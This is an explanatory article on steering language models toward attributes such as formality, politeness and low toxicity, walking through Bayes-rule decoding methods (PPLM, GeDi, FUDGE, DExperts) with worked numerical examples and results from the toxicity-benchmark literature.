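# Steering Language Models Toward Social Attributes with Classifiers, Constrained Decoding and Rewards

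## What does it mean to steer a language model toward an attribute?

Controlled text generation is an area of natural language processing that tries to make a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a topic, a formal register, a polite tone or freedom from insults. Researchers call this property an attribute. A common tool is an attribute classifier, a second model that takes a text and returns the probability that it has the attribute. Developers can use that probability to alter the choice of each word as the language model writes, or they can use it as a reward to train the language model further until its texts score well. The best-known methods date from 2019 to 2021, and researchers mostly tested them on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a little over a hundred million parameters, while the largest current models have trillions.

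### Writing one token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The text so far is the prefix. For the prefix "so long and thanks for", their example model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. If the draw is "all", the model next gives 0.77 to "the" and 0.02 to "of". The program repeats these steps to produce the whole text and never revises a token it has added.

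The network does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer produces a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Writing z_v for the logit of token v:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

If the vocabulary held only the four words above, with logits of 2.18, 1.89, 1.10 and 0.47, the exponentials of the logits would be 8.85, 6.62, 3.00 and 1.60. Dividing each by their total, 20.07, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Much steering amounts to adding to logits. For example, adding 1 to the logit of "your" raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.32 and shrinks the other three probabilities by the same factor.

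In practice, programs rarely sample from the full distribution. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and most are bad continuations whose tiny probabilities add up to a real chance of nonsense. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, blamed this "unreliable tail" for the poor quality of sampled text and proposed nucleus, or top-p, sampling. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets all others to zero and rescales. With p = 0.9, the example keeps "all", "the" and "your" (together 0.92) and drops "that", and the remaining tokens then have probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Top-k sampling is a cruder method that keeps a fixed number of tokens. Truncation matters for steering because a classifier applied afterwards cannot restore a dropped token, however highly it scores that token.

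One more quantity turns up throughout the literature. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i ln P(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) )

In the example, continuing with "all the" gives the two tokens a perplexity of 1.7, and continuing with "all of" gives 10.7. Researchers use low perplexity as a quick but rough measure of fluency, usually computing it with a different model from the one that generated the text. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), which introduced one of the main steering methods, reports an average perplexity of 334 for the second lines of Shakespeare's closing couplets, against 44 for GPT-2's attempts at the same lines. Poor text can also get a low perplexity. In the paper's topic experiments, a fine-tuned model had lower perplexity than plain GPT-2, often because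 it repeated the topic words over and over.

### The goal, and the obvious way to reach it

Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text X, written P(X). Steering toward an attribute a means sampling from P(X | a) instead, the distribution of texts given that they have the attribute. The definition of conditional probability links the two:

P(X | a) = P(X) · P(a | X) / P(a)

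The first factor is the base model and the second is what an attribute classifier estimates. P(a), the share of the base model's texts that have the attribute, is the same for every X. (Bayes' rule gives a version of this for single tokens, and the decoding methods start from it.)

The formula also makes precise the requirement that steering leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. If two texts both certainly have the attribute, and the base model was three times as likely to write the first as the second, the steered model should be three times as likely too. Yang and Klein give the example of translating Spanish into formal English, where the translation is useless if it loses the meaning of the Spanish. When they passed translations through a separate model that rewrites text in a formal style, the average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.97, but BLEU, a measure of overlap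 with reference translations, fell from 22.0 to 9.6. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists two requirements, that the text meet the condition and that it stay fluent, helpful and varied. Its example is the reply "I can't answer" to an insulting remark about a child, which is harmless but unhelpful.

Rejection sampling can draw texts from P(X | a) without any new theory. The base model writes a text, the classifier checks it, and if it fails, the text is discarded and the model tries again. If the classifier gives a correct yes or no, the texts that pass follow P(X | a) exactly. The drawback is that rare attributes require many attempts. When a fraction q of the base model's texts have the attribute, the average number of attempts is 1/q, which is 2 for q = 0.5 and 100 for q = 0.01. To be 95 percent sure of at least one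 success at q = 0.01 takes 299 attempts. Getting two independent attributes in the same text, each with a frequency of 1 percent, takes 10,000 attempts on average.

Real tasks can fall at the bad end of this range. Yang and Klein asked GPT-2 to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a second line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence, and it never succeeded. That result is compatible with a success rate of at most about 2 percent, so one acceptable line would take at least about fifty attempts on average.

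Rejection works well for common attributes, though the early literature tends to overlook this. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-2 took 0.2 seconds to write a short continuation, while PPLM, an early method that steers with a classifier's gradients, took 14 seconds, long enough for the unsteered model to write seventy. Leaving aside the classifier's running time, rejection was therefore faster for any attribute that appeared in more than one in seventy texts. Avoiding toxicity usually meets this condition, since most of what a model writes is already harmless.

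### Where to intervene

Developers can steer a language model at five points. The easiest to change is the prompt. An instruction to be polite becomes part of the prefix and so changes every probability that follows, although small changes in wording can change the results considerably, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods. Developers can also change the text by shifting the hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes between input and logits, in a suitable direction. The logits themselves are easier to reach, because a program can raise or lower them without touching the inside of the network. A fourth method, best-of-n selection, leaves generation unchanged and picks the best of several finished texts. Finally, developers can change the weights, the network's trained parameters, which builds in the new tendency and requires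 no extra computation during generation.

Classifier-based steering mainly changes a model's logits or weights. The chief exception is PPLM, which alters hidden states. The choice depends partly on access to the model. When Yang and Klein were writing, the public interface to GPT-3 offered no gradients, so PPLM could not be used there. Their own method needed only the logits.

### Topics and social attributes

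The formula P(X | a) has the same form whether the attribute a is "about astronomy" or "polite", and much of the literature also treats such attributes alike. Liang and colleagues group topic, sentiment, formality, politeness and the avoidance of toxicity as attribute control, as opposed to the control of exact words or structure. This grouping is reasonable mathematically, but it hides a difference in what a classifier can determine from the text.

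The sentence "Your draft on inheritance tax needs another rewrite before Friday" has a clear topic that stays the same whoever says it, but its politeness depends on who is speaking to whom. From a supervisor to a doctoral student, it is ordinary feedback, perhaps a little brisk. From the student to the supervisor, it is startling. Between two old friends who share an office, it may be a joke. A classifier whose only input is the words must return the same score in all three cases.

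That score will be some kind of average. Suppose that 90 percent of readers would call the sentence polite if the supervisor wrote it, and 20 percent if the student did. Annotators who see only the sentence must imagine who wrote it. If half imagine the supervisor and half imagine the student, 55 percent of the labels will be "polite". A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would return 0.55, which is wrong for both writers, and more training data of the same sort would not help.

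A social attribute concerns how a text treats or relates people, and it depends on readers' judgement. Politeness, warmth, status and toxicity are examples. Readers can disagree about such an attribute even when they agree about who is speaking. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that judgements of toxicity depend on the raters, their cultural background and the context they infer, and that sarcasm and political discontent are among the difficult cases. The distinction between social attributes and others, such as topic, is a rough working one. Topic can also be hard to judge, although the evidence for it is in the text. Yang and Klein found no simple rule for deciding whether a text was on topic, so they counted related words instead.

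### The standard toxicity test

Researchers have steered toxicity more than any other social attribute, and for years they measured it in nearly the same way, using a test from Gehman and colleagues. To build the test, Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit and scored them with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. They sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring range so that toxic text, which is rare online, would be well represented. They then split each sentence in half and used the first halves as prompts, which averaged about 12 tokens. Of these prompts, 21,744 counted as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic.

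The model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. Perspective scores the toxicity of each continuation between 0 and 1. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher, the threshold for counting as toxic.

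Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both describe the worst of a prompt's continuations, so they can rank prompts differently from the average. A prompt with 24 continuations at 0.1 and one at 0.6 has a mean score of 0.12 and counts as a failure, while a prompt with all 25 at 0.45 has a mean almost four times as high and passes. Both figures also depend on how many continuations are sampled. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. A risk of 2.6 percent per continuation, the same for every prompt, would be enough to produce that 0.48, so it does not mean that half of GPT-2's output was abusive. On toxic prompts the two figures were 0.75 and 0.88.

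Gehman and colleagues then tested several remedies on GPT-2. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, so Perspective's toxicity scores depend on more than vocabulary. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.23, and PPLM to 0.17. PPLM's figure looks better than it should because the method was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt, and the worst of 10 is on average milder than the worst of 25. With 25 draws, the same risk per continuation could give a figure as high as 0.37. Selecting among finished texts also worked well. Welbl and colleagues let a larger model of their own make up to four attempts at each continuation, with a separate classifier judging the results, and the toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.05.

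All these numbers are based on scores from Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw built for moderating online comments. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. A score is meant as a probability, so, as Welbl and colleagues explain, 0.7 means that the classifier is more certain than at 0.5, not that the text is nastier. Whether the scores measure what the definition describes is disputed.

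Perspective's scores for the same text changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, often without notice. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 and found that the number rated toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the published output of UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.33 to 0.24, although the text was unchanged. A new method can therefore look better than it is when researchers compare it with figures from an older paper, and a fair comparison requires scores from the same date.

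Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to produce new scores. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study Perspective, which they call the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. They have also released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can keep studying those scores, but they cannot use the collection to score a new model's continuations.

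## How does a classifier change the next word?

The formula for P(X | a) describes whole texts, but a language model has to pick one token at a time. Bayes' rule gives a version for single tokens. Write x_1 … x_{i−1} for the prefix and x_i for a candidate next token. Then

P(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}, a) = P(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) · P(a | x_1 … x_i) / P(a | x_1 … x_{i−1})

The denominator depends only on the prefix. It is therefore the same for every candidate, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 takes care of it:

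P(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}, a) ∝ P(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) · P(a | x_1 … x_i)

The first factor is the probability the base model ordinarily gives the candidate. The second is the probability that the text will have the attribute, given the prefix plus the candidate. PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE all target this distribution and differ mainly in how they obtain the second factor. FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, applies the rule without modification.

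Here is one decoding step with invented numbers. The attribute is formality, the prefix is "Which seat do you", and the base model gives nonzero probability to only three tokens.

| Candidate | Base model | Classifier | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| prefer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| crave | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The base model was twice as likely to write "want" as "prefer". The classifier's probability for "prefer" is four times as high as for "want", so the steered model is twice as likely to write "prefer" as "want". The classifier also gives "crave" a higher probability than "want", but "crave" remains the least likely of the three because the base model rarely uses it here. In practice, programs work with logarithms, adding ln 0.2 = −1.61 to the log-probability of "want", −0.22 to that of "prefer" and −1.20 to that of "crave".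 Softmax then gives the same result.

Raising the classifier's probability to a power sets the control strength. With a power of 2, "prefer" rises to 0.85 and "want" falls to 0.11. Yang and Klein mostly leave the power at 1 because the result is no longer P(X | a) at any other value, but other researchers raise it freely.

The second factor is hard to compute because it concerns a text that does not exist yet. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, write it as a sum over every possible continuation y:

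P(a | x_1 … x_i) = Σ_y P(y | x_1 … x_i) · P(a | x_1 … x_i, y)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to generate, the sum has about 10^94 terms. Every method must therefore approximate it for each candidate token at each step.

### PPLM: changing the hidden states

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that avoids scoring the candidates one by one. PPLM alters the network's hidden states to shift its output toward the attribute. The base model's weights don't change, so a developer can plug in a new classifier without retraining anything else.

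PPLM works on the keys and values, lists of numbers that each layer of the network stores for every token already in the text. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through these numbers. To choose the next token, the program first runs the base model and scores the result with the attribute classifier. It then works backward through the network to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored numbers would raise log P(a | x) fastest. It moves the numbers a short way in that direction:

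ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log P(a | H + ΔH)

H stands for the stored keys and values, ΔH for the total change so far, and α for the step size, which sets the strength of control. The exponent γ controls how much the program evens out differences in gradient size. After three to ten updates, the program runs the network forward with the changed keys and values and samples a token from the new distribution. It then repeats the process for the next token.

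Without some restraint, this would soon produce nonsense, because a classifier can give high scores to strings that nobody would write. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered distribution has moved from the base model's. They also sample from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered one.

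The classifiers can be very simple. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues used a list of words, and the score was the logarithm of the total probability that the next token would be on the list. This requires no training. For sentiment, they trained a single layer with about a thousand parameters, whose input is the base model's hidden states averaged over the text.

"Plug and Play Language Models" tested its method, PPLM, on a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Human annotators judged 11.1 percent of the unsteered passages to be on topic. Sampling several passages and keeping the one that the classifier scored highest raised this to only 15.8 percent, while changing the hidden states raised it to 46.9 percent and doing both raised it to 51.7 percent. For sentiment, selection did as well as changing the hidden states, because positive and negative passages are common enough to turn up in a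 handful of samples. The unsteered model produced the wanted sentiment 19.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent for selection and 39.6 percent for changing the hidden states. Changing the hidden states also lowered the fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, while selection left it about the same. Combining the two produced the wanted sentiment 73.7 percent of the time, with a fluency rating of 3.29.

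PPLM has two weaknesses that the later methods try to fix. It is slow because every token requires several forward and backward passes through the whole network. Each update also considers only the next token, so a word that is harmless in itself but leads toward an insult gets no penalty until the insult is one step away.

### GeDi: a language model used as a classifier

An ordinary classifier needs a separate run for each candidate token, or tens of thousands of runs per step, but a language model gives a probability for every candidate in a single run. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021) therefore turned a language model into a classifier.

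They start from text labelled as having or lacking the attribute, and put a marker in front of each example that gives its label. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on this material produces a class-conditional language model, which writes text with the attribute after one marker and text without it after the other. During steering the program does not let this model write. It runs the model on the same prefix once with each marker and compares the results. If the two classes were equally common in training, Bayes' rule gives

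P(a | x_1 … x_t) = P(x_1 … x_t | a) / [P(x_1 … x_t | a) + P(x_1 … x_t | not a)]

Running the model twice, once with a positive marker and once with a negative one, is enough to score the entire vocabulary. Krause and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on film reviews, which they give the prefix "The party was". After the positive marker, the model gives "amazing" a probability of 0.09 and "awful" 0.01, and after the negative marker it gives the reverse. Ignoring the prefix's own contribution, "amazing" has a 0.9 probability of being positive and "awful" 0.1. The word "cinematic" gets 0.2 after both markers, which is far too high for a sentence about a party. But the score compares the two probabilities, so whatever the classes share cancels out, and "cinematic" scores 0.5 and is pushed neither up nor down.

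That cancelling mattered in their main sentiment test. They steered a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, using a smaller class-conditional model trained on film reviews, and had it continue the openings of 50 book chapters. Annotators rated the positivity of the results from 1 to 5. GPT-2 averaged 3.16 unsteered, 3.73 when steered toward positive text and 2.15 when steered toward negative text. When the class-conditional model wrote the continuations itself, 61 percent of them resembled film reviews. When it served only as a classifier to steer GPT-2, fewer than 5 percent did.

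GeDi does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Over a long text, the ratio between the two class probabilities becomes so extreme that the score is almost exactly 0 or 1 whichever token comes next. Krause and colleagues therefore take the t-th root of each probability, where t is the number of tokens so far. To compensate, they raise the scores to a large power, the control strength, which ranges from 30 for sentiment to 150 for topics. Suppose that the text before "amazing" or "awful" is equally likely under both classes. At the thirtieth token, the root brings the two words' scores to 0.518 and 0.482, and a power of 30 restores the original ratio of 9 to 1. The same power gives a ratio of 729 to 1 at the tenth token and only 1.7 to 1 at the hundred-and-twentieth. GeDi thus steers hard at the start of a text and weakly later on, and the rule for P(X | a) gives no reason to do so.

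A filter also removes low-scoring tokens altogether. In a test on the book openings, a separate classifier detected the wanted sentiment in 95 percent of texts with the filter alone, 86 percent with reweighting alone and 96 percent with both.

GeDi is much faster than PPLM. The large GPT-2 took 0.060 seconds per token unsteered, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. GeDi also needs only the base model's output probabilities, so Krause and colleagues could use a model with 345 million parameters to steer GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so GeDi could choose only among those.

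### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

Yang and Klein use a small, ordinary classifier but train it differently. In most of their experiments it is an LSTM, an older and lighter type of neural network than the transformer. They turn every prefix of a labeled text into a separate training example and give it the label of the whole text. If "I prefer the aisle seat" is labeled "formal", then so are "I", "I prefer" and "I prefer the".

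The classifier can predict whether a text will be formal from an opening as short as "I" because it learns from many texts, some formal and some not, that start in the same way. If a hundred of them begin with "I want" and twenty are formal, the prediction with the lowest expected error is 0.2. This prediction, which estimates the probability that the finished text will be formal, is the second factor in the rule. FUDGE stands for Future Discriminators for Generation.

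The estimate lets the steered model choose a word for its effect on what comes several words later. In one sample on the topic of space, the model wrote about "a mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but it made the model more likely to mention Earth later, and "Earth" was on the list. In a couplet, the model needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable of the line. After seven syllables it could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

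Each candidate still needs its own run of the classifier. To save time, Yang and Klein score only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. In their topic experiment, the average number of new topic words per text (a measure explained below) was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so the limit made little difference there. It would matter more if the base model rarely used the words that the attribute requires. In *DIRECTOR* (2022), Arora and colleagues removed the need for this limit by adding a second output layer to the language model. This layer scores every token in the vocabulary at once.

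Small classifiers can be less effective at steering text. When Krause and colleagues replaced GeDi's class-conditional model with an LSTM, the share of texts with the wanted sentiment fell from 96 percent to 73 percent.

### Combining several classifiers

Often a text should have more than one attribute. If two attributes are independent given the prefix, the probability that the finished text has both is the product of the separate probabilities. The program then simply adds both log-probabilities to the base model's logits, and nobody has to train a classifier for the combination. Yang and Klein took this a long way in their topic experiment, where a topic is a list of N words and the classifier estimates whether a given word will appear later in the text. Requiring all of them would be too much, so they ask for a random four. On average this adds the following amount to each candidate's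 logit:

(4/N) · Σ_j ln P(word j appears later | x_1 … x_i)

The independence assumption can make the estimated probability of getting both attributes too low or too high. Suppose a prefix has two equally likely endings, one both polite and formal and the other neither. Each attribute has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the true probability of getting both is 0.5. If one ending is instead polite and informal and the other is formal and rude, the product is still 0.25, but the true probability is zero. If the product were off by the same factor for every candidate, the error would cancel in the rescaling, but there is no reason to expect that. Weng and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the attributes are independent given the finished text. This holds in both cases because the finished text determines both attributes.

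How much this matters in practice seems to vary. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) steered a small dialogue model toward a given emotion and a given type of utterance, such as a question or a commitment. With FUDGE, 77.0 percent of replies had the right emotion when that was the only target, and 66.2 percent did when the model also had to produce the right type of utterance. Accuracy on the type of utterance rose slightly with both targets, from 41.1 to 44.2 percent. With the method from *DIRECTOR*, accuracy on emotion held steady, but accuracy on the type of utterance fell from 71.0 to 60.7 percent.

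Shin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fixed control strength, because a classifier applied equally strongly at every step also acts where grammar allows only one word. Their method gives the base model more weight when its distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, and weights the classifier by the same rule. This raised FUDGE's accuracy to 81.0 percent when emotion was the only target. When they steered for both attributes at once, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points for emotion and 1.4 for the type of utterance, so the main difficulty with combining attributes remained.

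### What the FUDGE experiments found

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topics and translation. In the Shakespeare couplet task, which unsteered GPT-2 had always failed, a program checked the metre, the rhyme and the sentence ending. They trained a separate predictor for each requirement, using 10 million texts sampled from the base model, a medium-sized GPT-2. Those texts contained practically no correct couplets, so a single classifier for the whole task would have had almost no positive examples, but each of the three properties was common enough to learn. FUDGE succeeded on 44 percent of the couplets, a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task succeeded on 21 percent, and PPLM succeeded on none. Shakespeare's own couplets scored 45 percent, largely because the checker rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed because its classifiers take the network's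 last hidden layer as input, and that layer may contain little information about sound.

The topic experiment followed the design of Dathathri and colleagues, with seven topics, 20 neutral openings and 420 continuations. Yang and Klein counted distinct words from a second list of related words that the methods had not received, because counting words from the original topic list would reward a model for repeating them. FUDGE produced an average of 0.59 of these words per continuation, against 0.48 for PPLM, 0.28 for a fine-tuned model and 0.22 for the base model. The lead over PPLM was statistically weak (p = 0.04). The difference was much clearer in direct comparisons by human raters, who marked 74 percent of FUDGE's texts and 45 percent of PPLM's as on topic, and gave the two similar marks for fluency. FUDGE finished in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

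FUDGE beat PPLM at topic control by reweighting the output, which corrects an earlier conclusion that altering hidden states works better. Dathathri and colleagues had drawn that conclusion because PPLM beat a simpler method that directly raises the probability of topic words at the next step. Yang and Klein's version of the simpler method also did badly, averaging 0.14 related words, fewer than the base model. It apparently failed because it considered only the next word.

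The gain was much smaller in translating transcripts of casual Spanish conversation into formal English. Applied to a translation model fine-tuned on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU stayed at about 22. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate model raised the score to 0.97 but lost much of the meaning. PPLM, which Yang and Klein had to adapt awkwardly to the task, did not improve formality, scoring 0.40.

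Many of the changes behind FUDGE's seven points were superficial. Yang and Klein report that it often corrected only punctuation or capitalization, such as capitalizing the first letter of "that was what you had to do". Some edits went further, such as removing the false start from "Ah, in my, in England, for example" to give "Ah, in England, for example". Both changes tidy the transcript, but a reader would hardly say they make the speaker more formal.

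The most important difference between these experiments is the source of the labels. A program can check whether a word appears later in a text or whether two lines rhyme, so Yang and Klein could label as many of the base model's own samples as they liked. No program can check formality, politeness or warmth. For formality, they needed a corpus that people had labelled, and they trained the classifier on its sentences about entertainment and music, then used it to steer translations of spoken Spanish. The comparison is imperfect because a translation has to keep the meaning of its source, which leaves less room for steering than an open-ended continuation does. Still, the best-known successes of FUDGE are on attributes that a short program can verify, so they are little evidence of how well it handles a social attribute.

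### When the classifier is exact

The rule gives exactly the right distribution under one condition. Let R(prefix) be the share of the base model's own continuations of that prefix that end up with the attribute. If the classifier returns R, the steered probability of a whole text is

P(X) · [R(x_1) / R(start)] · [R(x_1 x_2) / R(x_1)] · … = P(X) · R(X) / R(start)

Each numerator cancels the next denominator. For a finished text, R is 1 or 0, and R(start) is the share of the base model's texts that have the attribute, so the result is P(X | a). Rejection sampling produces the same distribution, but this program needs only one attempt per text. In the three-candidate example, an exact classifier would have to return 0.39 for the prefix "Which seat do you", because that is the average of its scores for the candidates, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

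*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) bounds the effect of small classifier errors on the steered distribution. If the classifier's estimates are always within a factor δ of the truth, the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the steered one is below (2L + 2) · ln δ for a text of L tokens. With δ = 1.1 and 50 tokens, the bound is 9.7, which permits a very large error. If the scores also satisfy the averaging condition, the bound falls to 2 · ln δ, or 0.19, regardless of the text's length. Meng and colleagues therefore train their classifier to satisfy that condition.

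R depends on the base model, but a classifier trained on other people's text estimates how texts in that collection tend to turn out. In the invented example, suppose the score of 0.2 for "want" came from a classifier trained on an online forum, where people who write "want" usually go on casually. If the base model would go on formally 60 percent of the time, the correct score is 0.6. With that score, "want" would keep a probability of 0.57 after steering, but the mistaken score cuts it to 0.31. Sampling settings can cause the same problem. If the program samples only from the ten most likely tokens, the continuations change, and so do the correct scores.

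There is some evidence of how this mismatch affects the results. Meng and colleagues repeated the translation experiment, but used Yang and Klein's formality classifier only to label 80,000 finished translations sampled from the base model. They then trained a new prefix classifier on these translations. FUDGE had reached a BLEU of 17.96 and a formality of 0.51 when starting from the translation model without fine-tuning. The new method reached a BLEU of about 21 and a formality between 0.52 and 0.54. Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the better match, but their classifier also takes the Spanish sentence as input and had seen conversations of the same kind in training, either of which could explain part of it. Formality hardly changed, so the mismatch seems to have damaged the translations more than it weakened the steering. Meng and colleagues note that their method also tended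 to replace words like "gonna" and delete "uh".

A mismatch between the training text and the text being steered is not always harmful. GeDi and PPLM both learned sentiment from film reviews and applied it to other kinds of text, and human readers still noticed the change in sentiment. Words like "delicious" and "terrible" keep much the same meaning in most settings. How casual or rude a phrase sounds probably varies more between settings, which would make social attributes harder to transfer, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

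Training the classifier on the base model's own samples works badly for rare attributes. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, 80,000 samples contain only about 80 positive examples. Meng and colleagues use the half-trained classifier to steer the sampling, which yields more positive examples, and then weight each sample to correct for the steering. *DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that the training signal still weakens when the attribute is improbable, and redesigned the classifier to strengthen that signal.

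Weng and colleagues avoid prefix training by approximating the base model once with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model for which a computer can sum exactly over all continuations. A new attribute then requires only a classifier for finished texts, which takes seconds to train, and steering adds about 10 percent to the running time. But this classifier must score a text by multiplying one weight per token, regardless of order or context. Weng and colleagues found that toxicity does not fully fit this form, although their method did well at reducing it. Politeness seems to fit less well, since "please" would have the same weight in "please sit down" and in "oh, please".

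## How do expert and anti-expert models steer, and how do they compare with a classifier?

FUDGE and GeDi estimate the probability that a text has the attribute and multiply by it. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that skips this estimate. It runs two fine-tuned language models beside the base model: an expert, trained on text with the wanted attribute, and an anti-expert, trained on text with the unwanted one. At each step the program adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits:

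P_steered(x_i | prefix) = softmax( z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the control strength. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula can also be written as

P_steered(x_i | prefix) ∝ P(x_i | prefix) · [ P⁺(x_i | prefix) / P⁻(x_i | prefix) ]^α

A token's score rises if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and falls if the expert gives it a lower one. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments gives "her" more probability than "his". Neither word is offensive, but "her" makes violence more likely a few words later. FUDGE learns to anticipate such continuations by training on prefixes. An expert learns this through ordinary language-model training, because training on many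 toxic comments makes the words that open them more probable.

The three models must share a vocabulary, since the program adds their logits token by token, but they can differ in size.

The program first truncates the base model's distribution with top-k or nucleus sampling, setting the logits of the dropped tokens to minus infinity. It then adds α times the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits and samples from the remaining tokens. Truncation comes first because the ratio of two tiny probabilities is unreliable. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.0001, the expert 0.001 and the anti-expert 0.000001. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000, so with α = 2 the token's weight would be 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100. It would outweigh every sensible candidate if truncation had not already removed it.

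A developer may have examples of unwanted text and none of the wanted kind. In that case the base model can serve as its own expert:

P_steered(x_i | prefix) = softmax( (1 + α) · z − α · z⁻ )

Setting α = 2 cubes the base model's probabilities and divides them by the square of the anti-expert's. If the anti-expert gives two tokens equal probability, a 2-to-1 ratio between their base-model probabilities becomes 8 to 1, so the output can become less varied.

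### From two experts to a classifier

The formula for DExperts contains no classifier, but under one assumption it turns into something close to FUDGE. Suppose the expert is an exact conditional of the base model, so that P⁺(x_i | prefix) is the probability of the token given that the finished text will have the attribute a, and the anti-expert is the same for texts that will lack it. Bayes' rule then gives

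P⁺(x_i | prefix) = P(x_i | prefix) · P(a | prefix, x_i) / P(a | prefix)

P⁻(x_i | prefix) = P(x_i | prefix) · P(not a | prefix, x_i) / P(not a | prefix)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the base model's probability. What remains is a ratio of odds, where the odds of an attribute are the probability of having it divided by the probability of lacking it:

P⁺(x_i | prefix) / P⁻(x_i | prefix) = odds(a | prefix, x_i) / odds(a | prefix)

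The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. DExperts therefore multiplies the base model's probability by the odds of the attribute raised to the power α, whereas FUDGE multiplies it by the probability of the attribute.

The formality example from the FUDGE section shows the difference. The classifier scored "want", "prefer" and "crave" at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, or odds of 0.25, 4 and 0.43. The exact expert and anti-expert follow from the same scores.

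| Candidate | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | DExperts, α = 1 | DExperts, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| prefer | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 6.26 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| crave | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

The expert's column is identical to FUDGE's result, because both are the base model's distribution given that the text will be formal. With perfect experts, a developer could sample from the expert alone and get P(X | a). DExperts overshoots P(X | a) even at α = 1, giving "prefer" a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.62.

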